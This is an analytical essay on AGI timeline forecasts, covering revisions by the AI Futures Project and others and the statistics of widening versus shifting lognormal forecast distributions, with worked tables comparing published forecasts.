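Cotra's forecast date has not yet arrived, so only the errors in her inputs can be measured. By 2022 she had lowered her median to 2040. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised the original model as overconfident because it used single values rather than distributions for inputs such as algorithmic progress. His criticism seems right, since estimates of algorithmic progress differ roughly tenfold between tasks. Including that range would have raised the probability of dates near 2030 without requiring Cotra to guess the direction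 of her error.

### How the AI Futures Project corrected itself

The AI Futures Project has published more about its own errors than most forecasters. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Todd notes that this was the group's single most likely path, not its median forecast, so some delay was to be expected.

The group's forecasts moved later during 2025. By December, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. Coding counts as fully automated once a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

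In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

If the rest of the scenario also unfolded at 65% of the predicted pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

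This correction assumes that the whole measured bias will continue, and its size depended on how the group averaged the predictions. Averaging within categories first gave the 65%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had reasons for preferring the categories, but the choice changed the estimate as much as five months of new data did. The group raised its estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% by August. At 75%, the simple rescaling puts the start of the period around August 2027 and the end around December 2028. At 90%, the period starts in March 2027.

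Meanwhile, the group's medians for full coding automation moved earlier again. The first two rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the last from Lifland and colleagues.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The spring revision followed faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Both forecasters had estimated that this length doubled every 5.5 months, and they changed their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length needed for full automation from three years to one.

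In the August forecasts, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Although they had the same data and model, their lower limits differed by five months and their upper limits by forty years.

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about a 1.7-fold speed-up, and the group's most aggressive model had given that a probability of less than 4%. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that METR's estimate put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect that in 2027 AI systems will be so capable at research that a company would choose them over the best human team working without AI. This milestone is harder than automating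 code, and in August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The group got new dates by keeping its model and discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for the new milestone was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, because growth then looked less explosive. Simple trend lines gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

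This is a reasonable way to use a surprise, but the futures that survived the filter came from the far tail of a model that had just failed, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why it failed. METR would also not have been surprised by an overall acceleration at Anthropic anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. At 1.3-fold, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.2-fold, which removes much of the case for moving the date.

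Within nine months, the group went from stretching out its scenario's timeline to finding part of the scenario too slow. The two findings differ in scope, since the February grade averaged many measures and the November estimate covers only AI's effect on research speed. But that measure was also behind the scenario in February, and a correction based on that lag would have been in the wrong direction before the end of the year.

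### Bias and scatter in a linked record

The direction of the errors has changed over time. The best-known predictions of the 1950s and 1960s gave dates that were far too early, researchers' 2016 forecasts were about right on most of what Alexander could check, and forecasts made since 2022 have mostly given dates that were too late. The average error across all three periods would depend almost entirely on how many forecasts the analyst collected from each.

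Since 2022, superforecasters have underestimated AI progress the most, followed by AI researchers and other experts. The newsletter readers were closer, and the AI Futures Project and company leaders mostly predicted advances too early. This order closely follows how soon each group expected powerful AI. All the groups were forecasting the same events, so when progress was fast, those who had expected the least were bound to have the largest errors. The ranking is weak evidence of who will be most accurate if progress slows.

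Accuracy on short-run questions also doesn't show whose AGI date to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, there was no significant link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, including those from AI.

The dozens of recent errors come from very few surprises, including the jump in language models around ChatGPT in 2022 and the arrival of reasoning models such as o3 in late 2024, along with the faster trend that followed. Even if forecasters had no lasting bias, two independent surprises would push errors in the same direction half the time. If errors had an average correlation of 0.5, a record of any length would provide no more information than two independent errors.

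The evidence for a lasting bias is stronger for superforecasters than for the other groups. They underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2022, and after four years of feedback they were still underestimating it in the spring of 2026. When they forecast a year or two ahead, correcting for a small part of that bias seems justified. The AI Futures Project's errors changed sign within a year, so its record doesn't justify shifting its forecasts in either direction.

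The scatter is easier to defend, and the 2016 survey is the best source for it because its list includes the milestones that AI had not reached. By the Kaplan–Meier estimate, 21% of milestones took at most 0.6 times as long as forecast, and 38% took more than 1.2 times as long. A lognormal distribution fitted to both figures has a median ratio of actual to forecast time of about 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.62 in the natural logarithm, so its 80% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.2 times the forecast time.

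That interval is probably too narrow for AGI. It treats the 32 milestones as independent, relies mainly on forecasts of ten years or less, and leaves out the later results in mathematics. The most extreme resolved forecasts of ten years or more in the first table have ratios from about 0.03 to 3.9. These cases overstate the usual scatter because people noticed them for being extreme, but they include large misses in both directions.

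## How widening changes the probability of AGI by a given date

Large past errors in both directions are a reason to widen an AGI forecast without moving its median. Widening raises the chances of very early and very late dates by an amount that depends on the forecast, the size of the errors and how much uncertainty the forecaster already included.

The calculation is simplest for a *lognormal* forecast, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal curve. This shape suits AGI because the wait equals the progress still needed divided by the pace of progress, and forecasters are unsure of both. If the logarithms of the progress needed and the pace are independent, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.33, the logarithm of the wait has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.11) = 0.6. The progress needed may be harder to estimate than the pace. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that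 even if the trend in the length of tasks AI can do continues exactly, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

In *Timelines June 2025* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel also calls AGI dates "very lognormal", but for a different reason. The computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, and he thinks this can't continue beyond the decade. The yearly chance of AGI should then drop, leaving a long tail of late dates.

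Let m be the median wait in years and σ the *log spread*, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. With Φ as the function that turns a position on the normal curve into a probability,

chance within t years = Φ(ln(t/m)/σ)

Widening by a factor k replaces σ with kσ. At the median, ln(t/m) is zero, so the probability stays at 50% for any k. At every other date, dividing by the larger kσ moves the probability closer to 50%, raising it for dates before the median and lowering it for dates after.

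### A median of ten years

A forecast with a median of 10 years and a log spread of 0.6 has an 80% interval of about 4.6 to 22 years. The table compares widening this forecast with shifting it.

| Forecast | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 12% | 50% | 12% |
| Widened, k = 2 | 28% | 50% | 28% |
| Shifted to a median of 7 years | 29% | 72% | 4% |
| Both | 39% | 62% | 19% |

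Widening the forecast and shifting it earlier have almost the same effect on the probability of AGI within five years. But widening more than doubles the probability that AGI takes over 20 years, while shifting cuts it by two-thirds. If a summary gives only the doubled probability of AGI within five years, it omits that widening also makes a long wait more likely.

The chance that AGI arrives between five and 20 years from now falls from 75% to 44% when the forecast is widened.

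Widening also affects the mode, median and mean differently. The most likely arrival time, the peak of the curve, moves from 7 years away to 2.4. The median stays at 10 years, and the average wait rises from 12 years to about 20.5. Two people who apply the same correction could therefore report that AGI is closer or further away, depending on which number they quote.

Widening never raises the chance of AGI by an early date above 50%. With k = 2, it adds at most 16 percentage points, at the date for which the stated probability was 9%. A factor of 2 is also a big correction, because it means past outcomes were twice as scattered as the forecasters' own distributions implied. With k = 1.25, the chance of AGI within five years rises only from 12% to 18%.

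### How far the median can move

An analyst might both widen a forecast and move its median later, perhaps because large projects usually run late. Widening makes AGI by an early date more probable and the later median makes it less probable, so the net change depends on which effect is larger.

Call the new median m′. The chance by an earlier date t stays the same if

ln(m′/t)/(kσ) = ln(m/t)/σ

The log spread cancels, which leaves

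m′ = m × (m/t)^(k − 1)

So if k is above 1, the median can move later by a factor of up to (m/t)^(k − 1) without lowering the chance of AGI by date t. The table shows the latest such median when the stated median is 10 years.

| Early date | k = 1.25 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 15 years | 22 years | 50 years |
| Within 5 years | 11.9 years | 14 years | 20 years |
| Within 8 years | 10.6 years | 11.2 years | 12.5 years |

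At very early dates, strong widening raises the probability of AGI more than even a long delay lowers it, but close to the median almost any delay has the larger effect. If an analyst adds the median railway's 20% delay and widens the forecast by a factor of 1.25, the probability of AGI within five years barely changes.

The formula also works for dates after the median, where the factor is below 1. With k = 2, the median can move from 10 years to 5 before the chance of waiting more than 20 years falls below the stated forecast's. That is why the last row of the first table has a higher chance of a late date than the stated forecast, even though the row's median is three years earlier.

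In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader, for example, gives a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. Taking other experts' views into account makes this reader's distribution a bit wider and its median later, but also raises the probability of very short waits. The two effects are compatible. When k is 1.2, the chance within one year falls only if the median moves from 5 years to beyond 6.9.

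### Whose forecast gets wider

The same widening can make early AGI more or less probable, depending on the forecast's median. The next table gives the chance of AGI within three years for four forecasts with a log spread of 0.6.

| Median | As stated | Widened, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 82% |
| 3 years | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 2% | 16% |
| 24 years | 0.03% | 4% |

Widening raises the probability of AGI within three years by the most percentage points in the ten-year forecast. The relative increase is largest in the 24-year forecast, a factor of more than 150, but AGI within three years remains unlikely.

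Published forecasts are rarely lognormal, but an analyst can still widen them by replacing each stated probability with Φ(z/k), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, z is the value at which Φ equals the stated probability, and k is the widening factor. With k = 2, a stated 80% becomes 66%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a good test because its definition of AGI is unusually precise. The system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals, be commercially available, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that it exists. The median expert gave AGI under this definition an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The experts' dates assume that it does, so their 25% chance of AGI by 2039 falls to about 20% without that assumption.

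Scott Alexander's forecast is earlier and uses a different threshold: AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he gave a 25% chance of this by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The earliest forecasts here are from Lifland and colleagues, who gave probabilities of 35% to 65% that AI would beat top experts before 2028. For contrast, the table includes the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would believe by 2030 that AGI exists, according to the research group Convergence Analysis.

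| Forecast | Date | As stated | Widened, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | by 2030 | 1% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | by 2039 | 20% | 34% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | by 2100 | 80% | 66% |
| Alexander, 2026 | by 2027 | 25% | 37% |
| Alexander, 2026 | by 2045 | 75% | 63% |
| Lifland and colleagues, lowest | before 2028 | 35% | 42% |
| Lifland and colleagues, highest | before 2028 | 65% | 58% |

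Widening raises the low end of Lifland and colleagues' range and lowers the high end, halving its width. In the panel's forecast, widening makes AGI by 2039 much more likely and AGI this century less likely.

Widening raises the probabilities of confident sceptics the most in relative terms. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, sees essentially no chance of AGI within seven years. A commenter in the forum thread *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* puts the chance by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. With k = 2, a chance of exactly 1 in 10,000 becomes about 3%.

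That 3% is only rough, because it depends on the shape of the normal curve far out in the tail. But past forecasts don't support the stated figure either. By the counting argument for ranked errors, an analyst would need a record of about 10,000 comparable forecasts to back a probability that small. A sceptic can still argue for the stated figure from the nature of the technology. Bouchard cites the view of about three-quarters of AI experts that scaling up language models won't lead to AGI. This is a reason for a late median, but it can't justify a probability near zero, because a quarter of experts don't share that view.

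### Errors in years or in ratios

All these results treat errors as ratios. An analyst who measures errors in years gets a different answer from the same forecast.

Suppose the median is again 10 years and the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 6 years. Doubling the standard deviation to 12 years puts 20% of the distribution before today. AGI hasn't arrived, so the analyst has to remove that part and scale the rest up to 100%. The stated forecast needs the same correction, but only 5% of it falls before today.

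| Scale and width | Median | Within 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios, as stated | 10 years | 12% | 12% |
| Ratios, k = 2 | 10 years | 28% | 28% |
| Years, as stated | 10.4 years | 16% | 5% |
| Years, k = 2 | 13.1 years | 17% | 25% |

Widening on the scale in years hardly changes the chance of AGI within five years but makes a wait of more than 20 years five times as likely. The extra width on the early side mostly falls before today and is dropped. With k = 4, the chance of AGI within five years drops to 12%, below its starting value, and the median arrival date is more than 20 years away. An analyst could therefore turn wide uncertainty into an argument for late AGI by choosing this scale.

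Ratios fit better than errors in years for the forecasts that Mullins checked, but they can exaggerate the chance of very early dates. With k = 4, the ten-year forecast gives AGI a 17% chance of arriving within the next year, and as k grows, the chance of AGI by any future date, even tomorrow, approaches 50%. Forecasters usually know more than that about the coming months, because they can see which systems companies are testing and what those systems still can't do. It makes sense to check a strongly widened forecast against this evidence before relying on its probabilities for the first year or two.

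### Counting the same uncertainty twice

Past errors measure the total scatter of outcomes around forecasts. An AGI forecast given as a distribution already includes some uncertainty, so adding the past errors to it counts much of that uncertainty twice.

The 2016 survey's milestones, including those still open, gave a log spread of about 0.62. The ten-year forecast discussed earlier has a stated log spread of 0.6. If the survey is a fair guide, the correct log spread is 0.62, and the chance of AGI within five years rises from 12% to 13%. If the analyst instead adds the past errors to the stated distribution as independent noise, the log spread becomes √(0.36 + 0.38) = 0.86, and the chance rises to 21%, almost entirely because this method counts the same uncertainty twice.

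Adding past error to a forecast's stated uncertainty is right only when the stated distribution leaves out the source of that error. A model's output often leaves it out, but a forecaster's overall judgement usually includes it. The safest k is the scatter measured by recalibration, which uses the probabilities that past forecasts gave, because this scatter is relative to the uncertainty forecasters had already stated.

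Many AGI forecasts are already wider than the 2016 record. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in early 2026, gives his own distribution for transformative AI and describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table compares the log spreads of these two forecasts with those of the panel and of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. According to Convergence Analysis, Bengio said in 2023 that he was 90% confident human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. For lopsided forecasts, the table gives the log spread below and above the median.

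| Forecast | Median wait | Stated range | Log spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | 10 years (midpoint) | 90%: 5 to 20 years | 0.42 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | 24 years | 50%: 13 to 39 years | 0.9 below, 0.7 above |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 4 years | 80%: 1 to 25 years | 1.1 below, 1.4 above |
| Ord, 2026 | 12 years | 80%: 3 to 100 years | 1.1 below, 1.7 above |

Only Bengio's forecast is narrower than 0.62, and it would need a k of about 1.5. The record gives no reason to widen the other three, though it probably understates the scatter for AGI. Even so, justifying k = 2 for the panel would require believing that about one forecast in five misses by more than a factor of eight in one direction or the other.

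Applying k = 2 to Kokotajlo's distribution gives an implausible result. Doubling the spread on a log scale squares every ratio to the median, so his 80% interval of 1 to 25 years becomes three months to about 156 years. His forecasts for superintelligence were wider than the original interval even before any adjustment. A commenter on Ord's essay gives those 80% intervals as 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Eli Lifland.

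Some forecasters already allow for the chance that their whole picture is wrong. Alexander, whose median is 2034, attributes part of his probability of AGI after 2045 to a residual worry that he is fundamentally mistaken. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose median is around 2075, gives AGI a 3% to 10% chance within 10 to 15 years and says the figure would be lower without some allowance for model uncertainty. Both have added probability to the tail that their main argument makes less likely. Widening would do the same, so applying it to their forecasts would partly repeat a correction they have already made.

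If the panel's figures are medians of individual answers, as the wording suggests, they include each expert's own uncertainty but only a small part of the disagreement between experts. An analyst could reasonably widen them to account for that disagreement. If the disagreement were as large as the typical expert's own uncertainty, combining the two would multiply the log spread by √2, giving a k of about 1.4.

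### A chance that AGI never comes

A lognormal forecast assumes that AGI arrives eventually. A collapse of civilisation, a lasting ban or an unexpectedly hard problem could prevent it, and Benson-Tilsen mentions all three as reasons for his long late tail. Lifland and colleagues' forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down substantially, so their probabilities also have to be lowered to account for the chance of such a slowdown.

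If q is the chance that AGI never arrives, the formula becomes

chance within t years = (1 − q) × Φ(ln(t/m)/σ)

where m is now the median wait if AGI does arrive. Set q to 20% in the ten-year example. The overall median is then 12.1 years, because it takes longer for the total probability to reach 50%. Widening by k = 2 moves it to 14.7 years. The chance within five years still rises, from 10% to 23%, while the chance that AGI takes more than 20 years or never comes rises from 30% to 43%.

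If a forecast includes a probability q that AGI never arrives, widening the forecast raises the probability of AGI soon and also moves the overall median later. An analyst would have to raise q to about 65% to cancel the increase in the probability of AGI within five years.

This calculation widens only the dates and leaves q unchanged. The method used on the published forecasts also changes q, the chance of never, raising it from 20% to 34% in the example. We can't tell from past errors which is better, because an event that hasn't happened may still happen. It seems more honest to treat q as a separate judgement and try several values than to let k change it automatically.

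### Railways or benchmarks

Widening a forecast requires only an estimate of how scattered past errors were. Shifting it also requires choosing a direction, and that choice depends heavily on which earlier forecasts count as similar to a forecast of AGI.

The median lead-time ratio was 1.2 for railways and about 1.0 for the 2016 survey's milestones. For the benchmark and revenue forecasts for 2025, 0.7 is a fair middle figure. Here is how each ratio changes the ten-year forecast if the log spread stays at 0.6.

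| Reference class | New median | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 12 years | 7% | 38% | 20% |
| AI milestones, 2016 | 10 years | 12% | 50% | 12% |
| AI benchmarks and revenue, 2025 | 7 years | 29% | 72% | 4% |

The chance of AGI within five years is four times as high with the benchmark class as with railways. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander calls trading base rates like these "reference class tennis". In his example, the risk of extinction seems near zero if judged by major inventions, none of which has killed humanity, but near 100% if judged by earlier human species, which more intelligent ones repeatedly replaced. Neither estimate is informative without an argument for why its reference class is the right one.

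The case for comparing AGI with large projects is that it may require huge data centres, long supply chains and thousands of people, and that company leaders' own deadlines have tended to slip. But the railway figure comes from projects with an approved plan and a known method of construction, and there is no agreed design for AGI. Railway promoters also gain from promising an early opening. An AI company's chief executive might too, but a panel of superforecasters has no obvious reason to promise early dates.

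Benchmark forecasts have the advantage of involving the same technology as AGI forecasts, and often the same forecasters. But companies can train AI on benchmark-like tasks because a computer can check the answers. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord argues that this explains much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, and that most other skills can't be checked this way. To learn to run a café this way, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. AGI also arrives only when the last essential ability does, so its date doesn't move if nine abilities come early and the tenth comes on time.

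The benchmark class looks like the better guide for forecasts one or two years ahead, but neither class justifies a full shift in a ten-year forecast. Averaging the railway and benchmark rows gives an 18% chance that AGI arrives within five years, a 55% chance within ten and a 12% chance after 20, which is only modestly different from the original forecast.

Forecasters' own revisions are another reason for caution about shifting. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) reports that they mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. It adds that a consistent forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A forecaster who could predict it would already have made the revision. A shift based on the last year's errors would have been in the wrong direction twice in that period.

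### The argument over wide uncertainty

Alexander criticises people who conclude that AGI must be far away because nobody knows when it will come. He points out that when nobody knows the date of something, it sometimes turns out to be soon. He is right about anyone with a late median and a narrow distribution, but the same uncertainty is an equally good reason not to be sure that AGI will arrive next year.

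Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make a related case on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they say that the necessary breakthrough could take another ten years or come tomorrow, so humanity should react soon. They give the example of Wilbur Wright, who once predicted in a low moment that powered flight would take a thousand years, but flew with his brother about two years later. This is a single forecasting error, remembered because it was so large, and Simon and Newell's chess prediction is an equally memorable error in the other direction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for acting because AGI might come soon, and don't claim that wide uncertainty makes AGI probable soon.

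Greg Colbourn makes a similar argument in the *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* thread. He proposes treating the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median, as the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. That deadline depends heavily on the forecast's width. In the ten-year example, widening by k = 2 moves the 10% date from 4.6 years away to 2.1, while shifting the median to 7 years moves it only to 3.2. If the widening is partly double counting, much of the urgency is unwarranted.

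A commenter in the thread objects that the forecasts behind Colbourn's figure use poor definitions. One of them, a Metaculus question, requires a system that can pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and play an old video game, among other things, and such a system might not be dangerous at all. The objection seems fair, because widening a forecast doesn't help with planning for dangerous AI if the forecast is about a different event.

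In a Forethought essay, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines, which allow for AGI arriving either early or late, rather than short or long ones. His main reason is that well-informed people still disagree, and a narrow forecast gives almost no chance that the others are right.

Suppose two equally credible forecasters have medians of 3 and 24 years, each with a log spread of 0.6. Averaging their probabilities gives a median of 8.5 years and a log spread of 1.2, twice what either of them stated. The chance of AGI within three years is then 25%, compared with 50% for the early forecaster and almost zero for the late one. The chance of a wait longer than 24 years is also 25%. Averaging therefore makes early AGI far more likely than the late forecaster believed, and a long wait far more likely than the early forecaster believed.

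The remaining disagreement is mostly about decisions. The reader who commented on *Broad Timelines* accepts that forecasts should be wide but thinks most people working on AI risk should still focus on the possibility that AGI arrives soon, because an early arrival would be riskier and because it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. These reasons don't change the probabilities, but they can justify giving an early date more weight than its probability alone would.

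Ord agrees that governments should hedge against early AI, but he also warns against dropping work that takes longer to produce results. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project loses about a fifth of its expected value. A project with ten times the impact would easily make up for that loss. Widening the ten-year forecast would raise the loss from 12% to 28%, but it would also raise the chance of having more than 20 years by the same 16 percentage points.
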